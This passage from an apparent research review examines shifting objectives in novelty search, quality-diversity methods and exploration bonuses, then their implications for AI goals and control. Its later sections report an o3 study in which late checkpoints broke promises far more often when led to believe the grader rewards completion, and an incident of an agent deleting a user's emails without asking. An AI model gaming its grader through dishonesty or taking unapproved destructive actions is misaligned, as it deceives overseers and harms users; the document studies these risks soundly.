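The two versions that kept an archive but no grid did worst. The human ratings show hardly any advantage over a fixed prompt with no search. In a separate poetry task with GPT-4, the grid reached a QD-score of 130, against 99 for repeatedly rewriting a single poem and 76 for generating unrelated poems. However, GPT-4 also gave those scores.

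The search can go wrong even though the judge's ranking doesn't change. The judge's quality scores mostly agreed with human ratings, but the agreement weakened for scores between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts contained phrases that the judge scored highly but people didn't like. Because the score needed to enter each cell only rises, as the run goes on the search spends more of its time in this range, where the judge's ranking is least reliable.

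### A frozen judge with the archive in its prompt

It is hard to write a formula for whether something is interesting. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using language models instead, since they have learned human ideas of what is interesting from large amounts of text. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, build this into a system that invents tasks for a simulated robot:

1. Pick a task from the archive at random and retrieve the archived tasks most similar to it, including ones the robot failed.
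2. Have a language model propose a new task that is interesting and learnable, given those examples.
3. Have a language model write the code for the simulated world and the reward.
4. Retrieve the archived tasks most similar to the new one, and ask another model whether the new task is interesting compared with them. If not, discard it.
5. Train the robot on the task and add it to the archive as learned or failed. After a failure, the system first tries changing the task a limited number of times.

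The judge in step 4 has frozen weights, but its verdict on a task can change. The same prompt always produces the same probabilities. The prompt contains a few archived tasks as well as the new one, so the verdict depends on both, much as the novelty score F(x, R) depends on a solution and a reference set. When the archive grows, retrieval can return different tasks, which changes the probabilities for the judge's answer.

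Suppose the archive contains only tasks about crossing bridges, and the new task is to kick a ball into a goal. The judge will probably accept it. If the same task comes up again after the archive has filled with ball games, the prompt will list several similar tasks with the goal in slightly different positions, and the judge will probably reject it. The task, the model and the instructions are the same in both cases. Only a new archive entry similar enough to be retrieved can change the verdict, just as only a close neighbour can change a novelty score.

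But a language model can also rate the same idea more highly as the archive grows, which can't happen with a novelty score and a permanent archive. The model judges whether a task is worthwhile as well as whether it is new. A bridge with gaps and moving segments might seem arbitrary at first, then look like a sensible next step once the archive holds a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. In one run, OMNI-EPIC proposed this combination after the robot had learned both parts, although Faldor and colleagues didn't check how the judge would have rated it earlier.

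Irrelevant changes in the prompt can also affect the verdict. In the story experiments, shuffling the examples in the story-writing prompt lowered the human quality ratings from 4.133 to 3.500, and a judge may be just as sensitive to the order of its examples. An engineer could separate the causes by saving each prompt. Asking the judge again with the same prompt measures random variation, shuffling the archived tasks measures the effect of order, and replacing them with the tasks retrieved later in the run measures drift.

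Faldor and colleagues tested two reduced versions of OMNI-EPIC, one without the archive and one without the request for interesting tasks. They sorted the tasks from all versions into a common grid and counted the filled cells. In three runs per version, where they assumed the robot could learn every task, the full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version. In five shorter runs with real training, it also created significantly more tasks that the robot learned and a language model judged interesting.

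These results show that the archive and the interest in novelty help, but they don't isolate the judge's effect. The version without interestingness removed the judge and also changed the proposer's prompt. In the one run with reported counts, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected only 1 task. The proposer's own prompt already included similar tasks, so the proposer may have prevented most repeats itself.

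Unlike the count of filled cells, the count of interesting tasks can depend on the order in which the robot learns them. If it learns to fetch one object and then to fetch three objects from different rooms, both tasks may count as interesting. If it learns the harder task first, the easier one may count as uninteresting. The same two tasks can then give a total of 2 or 1, so the total isn't a fixed score of the archive, for the same reason that the k = 1 novelty score isn't.

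Nobody seems to have measured how often the judge's verdict on a task changes as the archive grows. The experiments on these systems never re-run the judge on an old task with a later archive.

### Scores set by past winners

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, small programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. Each round evolves a new warrior to beat the champions of all previous rounds, and the winner joins the list of opponents.

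A battle with N warriors is worth N points, spread evenly over time, and the warriors still running at each moment share the points for that moment. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. Within a round, the opponents are fixed and the search is ordinary MAP-Elites, with a grid based on how many parallel processes a warrior starts and how much memory it uses. The fitness function changes between rounds, as in other forms of coevolution, and the ranking of warriors can reverse if they beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

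Kumar and colleagues varied the number of past champions that a new warrior had to face. They ran 96 evolutions, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and counted circles of three among the champions. Facing the last 10 champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of circles by 77%. A larger archive reduces cycling in novelty search in a similar way.

They also point out that the fitness function should change less and less over the rounds, because each new champion is one opponent among a growing number. If a warrior's score were its average over t separate opponents, the newest opponent could change it by at most 1/t of the full range. This is only a rough guide, because the real battles put all the opponents in memory together. Novelty search doesn't stabilise in this way, because a solution's score depends only on its nearest neighbours, however large the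 archive is.

They measured progress with a fixed set of 317 human-written warriors that played no part in the search. The share of these that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds for every length of memory, even when the opponent changed completely each round. In a separate experiment with a static objective, they evolved each warrior against a single human warrior. These warriors beat or tied 27.9% of human warriors on average, while the best example they show from the full system beat or tied 84.5%. That example was hand-picked, and a run with many rounds may also test more warriors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing opponents.

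Champions from separate runs also came to perform more alike against the human warriors, though their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. It suggests that the changing scores lead different runs towards the same general strategy.

Replacing the grid with a single cell, so that each round kept only one warrior, significantly reduced performance within rounds, especially later ones. The opponents still changed between rounds, so this tests only the value of variety within a round. Circles among champions show that changing opponents can reverse the ranking of two warriors, but Kumar and colleagues didn't count these reversals directly. They could do so by ranking one set of warriors against each round's opponents and recording how many pairs change places.

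## Can the moving reward be made to stand still?

Novelty search recomputes its scores in every generation, so an outdated score does little lasting harm. Outdated rewards are a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions in an environment and learns to repeat those that led to high rewards. Most methods store a value estimate for each situation, or state, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from there on. The agent builds these estimates from past rewards, so they are reliable only if the reward is stationary, meaning that the same situation gives the same reward throughout training.

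### Bonuses that shrink with each visit

Some tasks pay a reward only at the very end, such as when a robot reaches an exit. To make agents explore in the meantime, researchers add a bonus for rarely visited states. A common version is

bonus = β/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, including the current one, and β sets how much the bonus counts. With β = 1, the first visit pays 1, the second 0.71, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The idea, as *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) explains, is optimism in the face of uncertainty: a state the agent hardly knows might turn out to be good. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a bonus of this type to train language models to reason, and filters it so that it doesn't overpower the reward for correct outcomes.

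As the bonus shrinks, value estimates lag behind it and stay too high. Suppose an agent estimates a room's reward by averaging all the bonuses it has received there, and another room always gives 0.15. From the 45th visit on, the first room gives less than 0.15, but the average still includes the high early bonuses and drops below 0.15 only after 159 visits. The agent therefore makes over a hundred visits to the worse room. Real methods usually give recent rewards more weight, which shortens the lag but doesn't remove it. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes the same two problems, that a falling bonus takes more data to learn from and that old bonuses persist in the value estimates.

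An agent that observes only which room it is in also can't see why the same room gives a reward of 1 on one day and 0.33 on another. Theorists call such a problem partially observable, and a policy that uses only the current state may be unable to solve it well. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) gives an example in which an agent starts between two rooms with just enough time to visit both. If it can't remember which room it visited first, the best it can do is choose at random each time it is in the middle, so half of its runs visit the same room twice. An agent that remembers its first choice visits both rooms in every run.

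Researchers tried to reduce the problem before anyone tried to remove it. One method, DeRL, trains separate policies for exploring and for the task, so that the moving bonus disturbs only the first. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) gives the agent its latest bonus as an input, along with a recurrent network that can remember the current episode. The bonus resembles a novelty score because it depends on the k nearest neighbours among the states visited earlier in the episode. The record of those states starts empty in each episode, so a network with enough memory could in principle work out this part of the bonus. But the bonus also includes a factor that tracks novelty over all of training, and the agent gets no direct information about that factor.

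### Giving the agent the counts

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, propose a more direct remedy called SOFE. The training program already stores the visit counts to calculate the bonus, so SOFE includes them in the agent's input.

Suppose an agent's nth visit to a room gives a reward of 1/√n. If the agent has visited room A three times and room B never, its next visit to A gives 0.5 and its next visit to B gives 1. After eight visits to B, the next visit to A still gives 0.5, but the next visit to B gives 0.33. If the agent sees only the rooms, the reward for B has changed. Letting it also see the visit counts makes the reward fixed, because "B, with counts 3 and 0" and "B, with counts 3 and 8" are then different states, each with a constant reward.

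For this to work, the input must contain every part of the bonus that changes, and the new counts must depend only on the old counts and the latest visit. Both conditions hold for plain counts. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also apply SOFE to two other bonuses. The first rewards states that are improbable under a bell curve fitted to the states visited so far, and the agent receives the curve's mean and spread as input. The second, E3B, encodes each camera image as a list of numbers, keeps a matrix summarising the encodings from the current episode, and gives a larger bonus for encodings unlike those already in the matrix. For E3B, the agent receives either the whole matrix or only its diagonal.

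They compared agents with and without the extra input in several environments:

- In three mazes of 32 by 32 cells with no goal, the agents with counts generally covered more of the maze. The same held in a large 3D game map with lava, water and jump pads.
- In a maze whose exit takes 75 coordinated actions to reach, agents without a bonus never got any reward. Three of the learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and a version of PPO with memory, came close to the best possible result only when they had both the bonus and the counts.
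- In MiniHack, a game with six connected rooms, E3B already worked without the extra input. In Procgen-Maze, where every episode has a new maze with new graphics, it reached the goal consistently only with SOFE.

A network with memory could in principle learn to keep the counts itself, but PPO with memory still did better when it received them. In the test with the 75-action exit, though, Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared only agents with no bonus, with the bonus, and with the bonus plus the counts. The counts also record where the agent has been, which is useful for finding an exit whatever the reward. Testing an agent with the counts but no bonus, or with the bonus and some other record of its path, would help show how much of the gain comes from making the reward stationary.

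The comparison with DeRL is less clear. It uses DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and chooses left or right. Only an agent that keeps going right reaches the reward of 1, and each step to the right carries a small penalty. On a grid of size 30, an agent that chooses at random succeeds in fewer than one in 500 million episodes. The table gives average scores for each method with three learning algorithms.

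| Grid size | DQN, DeRL | DQN, SOFE | A2C, DeRL | A2C, SOFE | PPO, DeRL | PPO, SOFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that SOFE does better on the harder grids, but this is true only with DQN. With A2C, DeRL was ahead on four of the five grids. At size 24, even the best SOFE result (0.65) hardly differs from that of DeRL with PPO (0.63), since both have standard deviations of about 0.26. SOFE is much simpler, because it trains one policy instead of two.

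### What the extra input costs

SOFE needs a second image-processing network to read the counts. For the 3D map, Creus Castanyer and colleagues had to divide the terrain into 24 by 24 squares and count visits per square. For E3B, the extra input was a 512 by 512 matrix.

The number of possible inputs grows much faster than their size. Even if the input recorded only whether the agent had visited each of the 576 squares, there would be 2^576 possible maps, a number with 174 digits. An agent can see only a tiny fraction of these, so it must generalise from the ones it has seen. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesise that neural networks are better at generalising than at following a moving reward, and their maze results support this.

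In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues reject the larger input for this reason. They study rewards that shrink when the agent has already visited similar states, and prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible score in general. Their own algorithm rewards each step by how much it adds to a fixed score for the whole path, and its basic version gives the policy only the current state and the time step. This loses nothing in a fully predictable environment with a fixed start, because the same actions always lead to the same places and the policy's history can be worked out from the time step. When outcomes are random, the history matters, and Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy that uses it is also computationally hard in general.

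An agent without memory can do worse with a bonus than without one. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an invisible path by trial and error. Over 10 runs each, adding the E3B bonus raised the success rate of two kinds of network with memory from about 0.17 to 0.56 and 0.63, while two older kinds gained only 0.03 to 0.04. The success rate of an agent without memory fell from 0.06 to almost zero. But the task requires remembering the path, so we can't tell from this result how much of the difficulty comes from the moving bonus and how much from the task.

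### A fixed rule and a moving destination

SOFE keeps the rule that produces the reward fixed, but where the agent goes still depends on its history. Creus Castanyer and colleagues showed this by giving trained agents false visit counts indicating that they had been everywhere except one spot. The agents headed for that spot. With different false counts, they would presumably have gone elsewhere.

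The redescription argument, that a constant rule with changing inputs is a constant objective, is literally true of such an agent. Its ranking of rooms and counts together never changes, but its ranking of rooms alone still reverses, as it did for A and B. SOFE gives the agent the counts that explain the reversal. You still need to know those counts to predict where the agent will go next.

A stationary reward can also be the wrong one. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. Inspection tells it whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display off. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. If each observation earns a bonus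 of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has seen it before, every policy that maximises the total bonus over 64 steps or more chooses play, because the display keeps supplying varied observations.

The policies in this proof can use their entire history, so nothing about the bonus is hidden from them. They still can't learn that the machine's alarm will never ring, because an alarm that has been silent so far might ring later. This is the only fact about the machine that waiting can't settle.

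### Showing a policy the archive

Plain novelty search gains nothing from SOFE because it has no value estimates that a changing reward could distort. SOFE could matter for methods that combine quality-diversity search with reinforcement learning, because they train a critic, a network that estimates value, and use it to improve solutions instead of relying on random mutation alone.

*Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) notes that diversity "is not stationary" because it depends on the current population. Its algorithm, QD-PG, trains one critic for quality and another for diversity, and recalculates the novelty rewards before each update. All solutions share the two critics, because a solution with its own critics would return with outdated ones if the search hadn't selected it for many generations. This keeps the estimates up to date, but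 the diversity critic still has to follow a changing reward, and the policies never receive the archive.

Other methods give the policy a target instead. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023) trains a policy whose input includes a target descriptor, such as a position to reach, and compresses the archive into that policy. The target means the same thing throughout the run, and the archive instead influences which solutions the algorithm keeps and improves. In *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the archive helps score solutions and choose which to train further, and in *EliteReplay* (2026) it supplies training data for a language model. No published quality-diversity method seems to give a policy a summary of the archive to make its novelty reward stationary.

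Such a summary would have to include everything the score depends on. For a MAP-Elites grid, that is one fitness value per cell. For a novelty score, it is every descriptor in the reference set, since any of them could be the nearest neighbour of a future solution. An archive of 10,000 final positions is 20,000 numbers, which a network could take as input, and a coarse map of how many solutions stopped in each area might do almost as well. But for the 32-number path descriptors that Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux used, even two intervals per number would give more than 4 billion cells. A learned summary would then be needed, and the reward would be only approximately stationary.

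If the policy is to plan beyond a single run, the summary must also contain whatever determines how the archive changes. With a fixed entry threshold, the old archive and the latest solution determine the new archive. If the algorithm adjusts the threshold, the policy also needs the threshold and the number of recent entries. If the algorithm retrains an encoder, the policy also needs the encoder's weights, so freezing the encoder would make the task far easier. The policy would also have to train with many different archives, whereas an ordinary run produces only one sequence of them.

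Conditioning on the archive would also require the search to save the archive, or a summary of it, with each solution, because the same network can behave differently when the archive changes. For example, a robot on a line might learn to stop far from every archived position. With only 0 in the archive, it might stop at 5. With 0 and 6 in the archive, the same network might stop at −3. The stored descriptor "5" would therefore be correct only for the first archive.

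### Measuring drift with probe solutions

Whatever a designer does about the moving reward, it would help to know how far it moves. A direct way is to choose a set of solutions, called probes, before the run and keep them out of the archive and the population. At any two moments, rank the probes by the score that selection would give them, and calculate the correlation between the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is a standard choice:

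correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of probes and d is the difference between a probe's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other.

In this example, five robots stop at different points on a line, k = 1, and the archive is the whole reference set. The table gives each robot's novelty score, with its rank in brackets, for a starting archive and two ways it might grow.

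| Probe stops at | Archive: 0 | Archive: 0, 1, −1 | Archive: 0, 6, 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 (4th) | 3 (4th) | 4 (1st) |
| 2 | 2 (5th) | 1 (5th) | 2 (3rd) |
| 5 | 5 (3rd) | 4 (3rd) | 1 (4th) |
| 9 | 9 (2nd) | 8 (2nd) | 3 (2nd) |
| 12 | 12 (1st) | 11 (1st) | 0.5 (5th) |

If the archive gains 1 and −1, every score drops by 1 but no rank changes, so the correlation is 1 and these probes show no drift in the effective objective. If it gains 6 and 12.5 instead, the rank differences are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 4. Their squares add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − 180/120 = −0.5, which means that probes the search used to rank low now tend to rank high.

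In novelty search with a fixed descriptor, the measurement takes very little computation. The mapping from genomes to behaviours is static, as Gašperov and Đurasević note, so each probe has to run only once. Comparing 1,000 probes with an archive of 10,000 solutions takes 10 million distance calculations for each moment measured. For AURORA, the designer would store the probes' sensor data and encode it again after each round of training. If a language model judges novelty, the designer would need to rank the probes twice with the same archive to get a baseline for the correlation.

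A few hundred probes spread over the descriptor space would give a much steadier figure than five. The correlation also ignores the size of the scores. Late in a run, when the archive is dense and all scores are small, tiny differences can reshuffle the whole ranking, so it makes sense to report the size of the scores as well.

No published study seems to have measured drift in this way. Salehi and colleagues came closest by tracking population averages for BR-NS, but an average can't distinguish the two cases in the table. The average falls from 6.4 to 5.4 in the first case and to 2.1 in the second, and neither drop is enough to tell whether the order has changed.

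Probes resemble the retesting that Gallotta and colleagues use to detect a changed environment. The algorithm in *Combining Kernelized Autoencoding and Centroid Prediction for Dynamic Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) retests a random 10% of its population at the start of each generation, and *Detect and Act* (2026) lists variants that retest fixed or archived points. These tests only detect that something has changed, whereas the rank correlation measures how much of the search's preference order is preserved.

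## Is a shifting search objective a change of goals, and does it make the search harder to control?

A rank correlation of −0.5 between two moments of a run means that the search now tends to rank higher what it used to discard. In novelty search, this shift doesn't change any of the robots. A robot that stops at 5 has a controller with fixed connection weights, which turn sensor readings into motor commands. Although the search kept this robot for being different, the archive isn't among the controller's inputs, so the robot doesn't seek difference and drives to 5 whether the search ranks it first or last.

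The formal objective (the selection rule) and the effective objective (its ranking at a given moment) both belong to the search, and are distinct from any goal that a selected solution may pursue. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) make a similar distinction for open-ended search, which aims to keep innovating without a final target. They distinguish the explicit incentives that drive the search from the agent incentives, which are whatever the resulting agents in effect optimise. For example, biological evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but it gave people hunger and sexual desire, and people who use birth control satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

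Many things produced by selection have no goal of their own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The small maze networks are probably closer to bottle caps than to planners.

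Even if a solution has a goal, that goal may differ from the objective used to select it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, since both earn the same reward in training. Suppose novelty search kept a robot that plans its way to the north-east corner. Once the archive holds several robots that reached that corner, the search discards this robot, but its goal is still to reach the corner.

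### What would make it a change of goals

A shift in selection can change a system's own goals only if the system has a goal that selection or training can alter. Some evolutionary systems do. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes work in which agents inherit an internal reward function and learn from it during their lives. When such agents evolve together, each one's success depends on how the others behave, so the internal rewards keep evolving towards no clear fixed point. The evolved reward needn't match the fitness function. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) recounts a 2009 experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which an exhaustive search found rewards that differed from the fitness function but led to high fitness.

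A change of goals also requires the same system to persist through the change. Novelty search changes its population by replacing individuals, so the population can behave differently even though no individual has changed. A single network that keeps learning throughout the run, like the agents in SOFE, is a better candidate for a change of goals.

An agent could also track the scoring process itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing a task even when that requires dishonesty, and the other implied that it rewards honesty. They then gave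 each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

If a search with a moving score selected agents like the late version, changes in the score could alter the agents' behaviour without any further selection. The agents would only have to learn that the scoring had changed. Højmark and colleagues didn't test a novelty score, and the maze robots have no beliefs about graders.

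A population's behaviour can also shift in ways that involve neither the score nor a goal. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits of language models that the reward doesn't target but training selects anyway. Similarly, if the robots that reach new places in a maze also tend to be fast, the population's average speed rises even though the descriptor doesn't include speed. The rise may stop when the archive makes nearby places more novel.

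### The control argument

A search can produce dangerous designs even if none of them has goals, so the distinction doesn't settle whether a moving objective makes the search harder to control. The argument that it does goes like this:

1. The designer of a novelty search fixes the scoring rule, but not which solutions will score highest later in the run.
2. Those solutions depend on what the search finds, and nobody can list its finds in advance.
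3. Approving a rule amounts to approving its outcomes only if you can tell which outcomes it will favour.
4. Therefore, approving the rule doesn't approve the outcomes.

For example, a designer might read the novelty formula, watch the first hundred robots spread across a workshop floor, and approve the search. Once robots have stopped all over the floor, the highest novelty score may go to a robot that ends up at the bottom of the stairs.

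The designer fixes more than the formula, though. The descriptor determines the ways in which a solution can be new, and a MAP-Elites grid lists every target before the run starts. The designer can leave the stairs off the grid, provided that the program discards solutions outside it instead of assigning them to the nearest cell. This limits where the search can go, but only in the respects the descriptor measures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a case in which researchers used MAP-Elites to find fast gaits for a six-legged robot, with a cell for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The grid included a cell for no foot contact at all, which they assumed would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows.

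The archive also makes the search easier to follow. In their maps, Mouret and Clune could pick out regions of good solutions by eye, and the designs changed smoothly from cell to cell. The design themes differed between runs, so one run's map predicts the next poorly. But within a run of novelty search with a fixed descriptor, the designer can use the stored descriptors to calculate how any place would score if a robot reached it now. On the workshop floor, this calculation would have shown the stairs rising in the ranking before any robot got there. The designer has to repeat the calculation as the archive grows, because the scores change.

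Ordinary fitness search also surprises its designers. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, which could learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever. If we had to know a rule's outcomes before approving it, we couldn't approve "collect dirt" either.

Still, if the objective is fixed, someone who thinks of the punctured bag can check whether the rule would reward it, and the answer holds for the whole run. Under a novelty score, a fall down the stairs may rank last in generation 10 and first in generation 500. The argument is right that approving a rule isn't enough, but that is true of most searches. The moving score adds a narrower problem, because checks on particular outcomes can become outdated during the run. This problem is mild for MAP-Elites, where the comparison within a cell never reverses and the QD-score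 gives a fixed way to compare whole archives.

The replies are weaker when the search learns its descriptor, as AURORA does. The designer no longer knows which differences will count as new, and each round of training can change them, so a calculation of what would score highest is valid only until the next round. The archive is also harder to interpret, because its coordinates have no names and AURORA drops some solutions when it re-adds the rest. Keeping the sensor data of dropped solutions would restore much of the record, but it would not restore the limit that a hand-chosen descriptor sets on where the search can go. Using a language model to judge what is interesting doesn't set that limit either, though the model can produce written reasons for its judgments.

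### What safety researchers say about open-ended search

Ecoffet and colleagues see indirectness as the main difficulty. A designer of open-ended search sets the incentives and the environment, which shape the products in complicated ways. They compare this to regulating an economy and leave open whether anyone can do it reliably. People bred foxes for tameness in only 30 generations, which suggests that a process like evolution can respond well to steering. But the cane toads people released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to fix.

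They also propose an experiment to measure predictability directly. You run a search for a while, copy its state, continue the copies with different random numbers, and see how far apart they end up. If the copies end in similar places, a designer can plan for the drift, because one trial run shows roughly where the real run will go.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

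- They are novel if, however much the observer has seen so far, some later product will be harder to predict than the ones before it.
- They are learnable if seeing more of the past always makes a given later product easier to predict.

A television that shows random noise fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing left to learn. If Doncieux and colleagues are right that novelty search in a closed maze ends up sampling behaviours uniformly, it eventually fails this condition too. Its scores keep shifting, but the search is no longer open-ended. Shifting scores alone are therefore not enough to create the dangers these papers describe.

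Hughes and colleagues think the definition of open-endedness matters for safety. If people can no longer understand a system's products, those products are no longer learnable for them, and the system is no longer open-ended from a human point of view. They also note that open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective that a designer could modify. They want such systems to bring unexpected and possibly important products to people's attention.

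Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make the strongest case that open-ended systems need safety work of their own. They define a future product's risk as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer has seen. A safety check fails over time when one product's risk is acceptable but a later one's is not. This generalizes the problem of expiring checks. They add that open-ended systems lack the fixed reward that helps people predict what an ordinary reinforcement learning system will tend to do.

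That contrast is too sharp for some of the algorithms they have in mind. They trace open-ended AI to evolutionary and quality-diversity methods, and one of these, MAP-Elites, has a fixed score for whole archives. Their definitions of novelty and learnability show only that later products get harder to predict, and those products could all be harmless. Their evidence from real systems is mostly about other problems. In one incident, an AI agent began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first, which is a serious failure of control but involved no novelty score or archive.

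Studies of agents that modify themselves come closer to answering this question. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines risks that arise from self-modification itself, such as when an agent changes its own tools. *SEABench* (2026) argues that earlier work found agents less safe overall after they evolved, but didn't show that particular changes caused the failures. Neither paper isolates the effect of a changing selection score.

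Sheth and colleagues discuss several objections to the view that open-endedness makes systems less safe. Groups of agents may develop cooperation without anyone imposing it, and open-ended search can make other systems more robust by finding inputs that break them. Sceptics add that constraints may fail, or may remove the benefits along with the risks. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled tests may not last in long, loosely constrained runs, and that a method can find other systems' faults and still develop its own. They ask for analysis before deployment and don't want to restrict development broadly.

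Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, including art, justice and love, would count as waste if judged only by reproduction. They conclude that it may be good if the agents from an open-ended search outgrow the incentives that produced them. This is a reason not to treat every gap between what a search selects for and what its agents pursue as a failure. But human history is a single case, and it gives little assurance that other agents would outgrow their incentives in a direction people like.

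### Minimal criteria

Some constraints can stay fixed while the novelty scores change. Lehman and Stanley (2010) proposed minimal criteria novelty search in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*. In this method, a solution can compete on novelty only if it meets a basic requirement, such as staying inside the maze. If the requirement depends only on the solution itself, part of the ranking stays fixed for the whole run, because solutions that meet the requirement always rank above those that don't, however novel the latter are.

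Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, tested how strict the criterion for reproducing should be. They used Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures with no novelty score or explicit competition. A creature reproduces if it settles where the colours on the ground match its own body closely enough, and its body then stays there as part of the ground. The researchers ran each world for 350,000 reproductions and sorted the creatures into 216 colour types.

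| Match required | Runs | Colour types that appeared (average) | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Hardly any change |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | Most varied behaviour, less order |
| None | 10 | 216 | Chaos, then stagnation |

Without a criterion, every creature reproduced regardless of what it did. Nothing preserved the ability to settle, and eventually no creature tried to. A minimal criterion used for control may also stop the exploration if it is strict enough to exclude every unwanted outcome. The experiment measured variety, not safety, so it doesn't show where a designer should set a safety criterion.

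Which individuals meet a criterion can also change during a run. In Chromaria the required match stays at 87.5%, but earlier creatures change the colours on the ground, so a body that fits in one generation may not fit in another. In the maze experiment of *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017), mazes and robots evolve together without a descriptor or a novelty archive. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) explains that each robot must solve at least one current maze, and at least one robot must solve each maze. Whether a robot passes therefore depends on which mazes exist at the time.

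*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses both fixed and shifting criteria to evolve language models alongside tasks. One filter removes models that produce gibberish, a standard that doesn't depend on the other models. The other removes tasks that no current model can solve, so a task that it rejects early might pass later. For safety, a designer would want a fixed criterion.

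Minimal criteria can also act too late, because the search has to test a solution to find out whether it passes. A failed test does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot may already have crashed. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark in which novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search within a small distance of behaviours that people know to be safe. If each new safe behaviour joins the safe set, however, the search can gradually move far from the original set. With a distance limit of 1, a search that starts at 0 can reach 10 after ten steps, far from anything a person approved. Measuring the distance only from behaviours that a person has reviewed would prevent this, but it would also stop exploration beyond that limit until the next review.

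### Fixed evaluators and human review

A fixed evaluator gives the designer a standard that the archive can't change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, parent selection drifts while the benchmark stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that its best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks in the full Polyglot benchmark, up from 14.2% for the initial agent. That gain is about a third smaller than the gain on the 50 tasks that guided the search, probably because the search had favoured agents that happened to suit those tasks. A fixed evaluator therefore works best alongside a second one that the search never uses.

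A fixed objective can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour over generations. The o3 results are another reason to use a hidden test, because a model that follows its grader looks the same as a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists safety evaluation under a changing judge as an open problem, including how independent the judge must be from the systems it judges.

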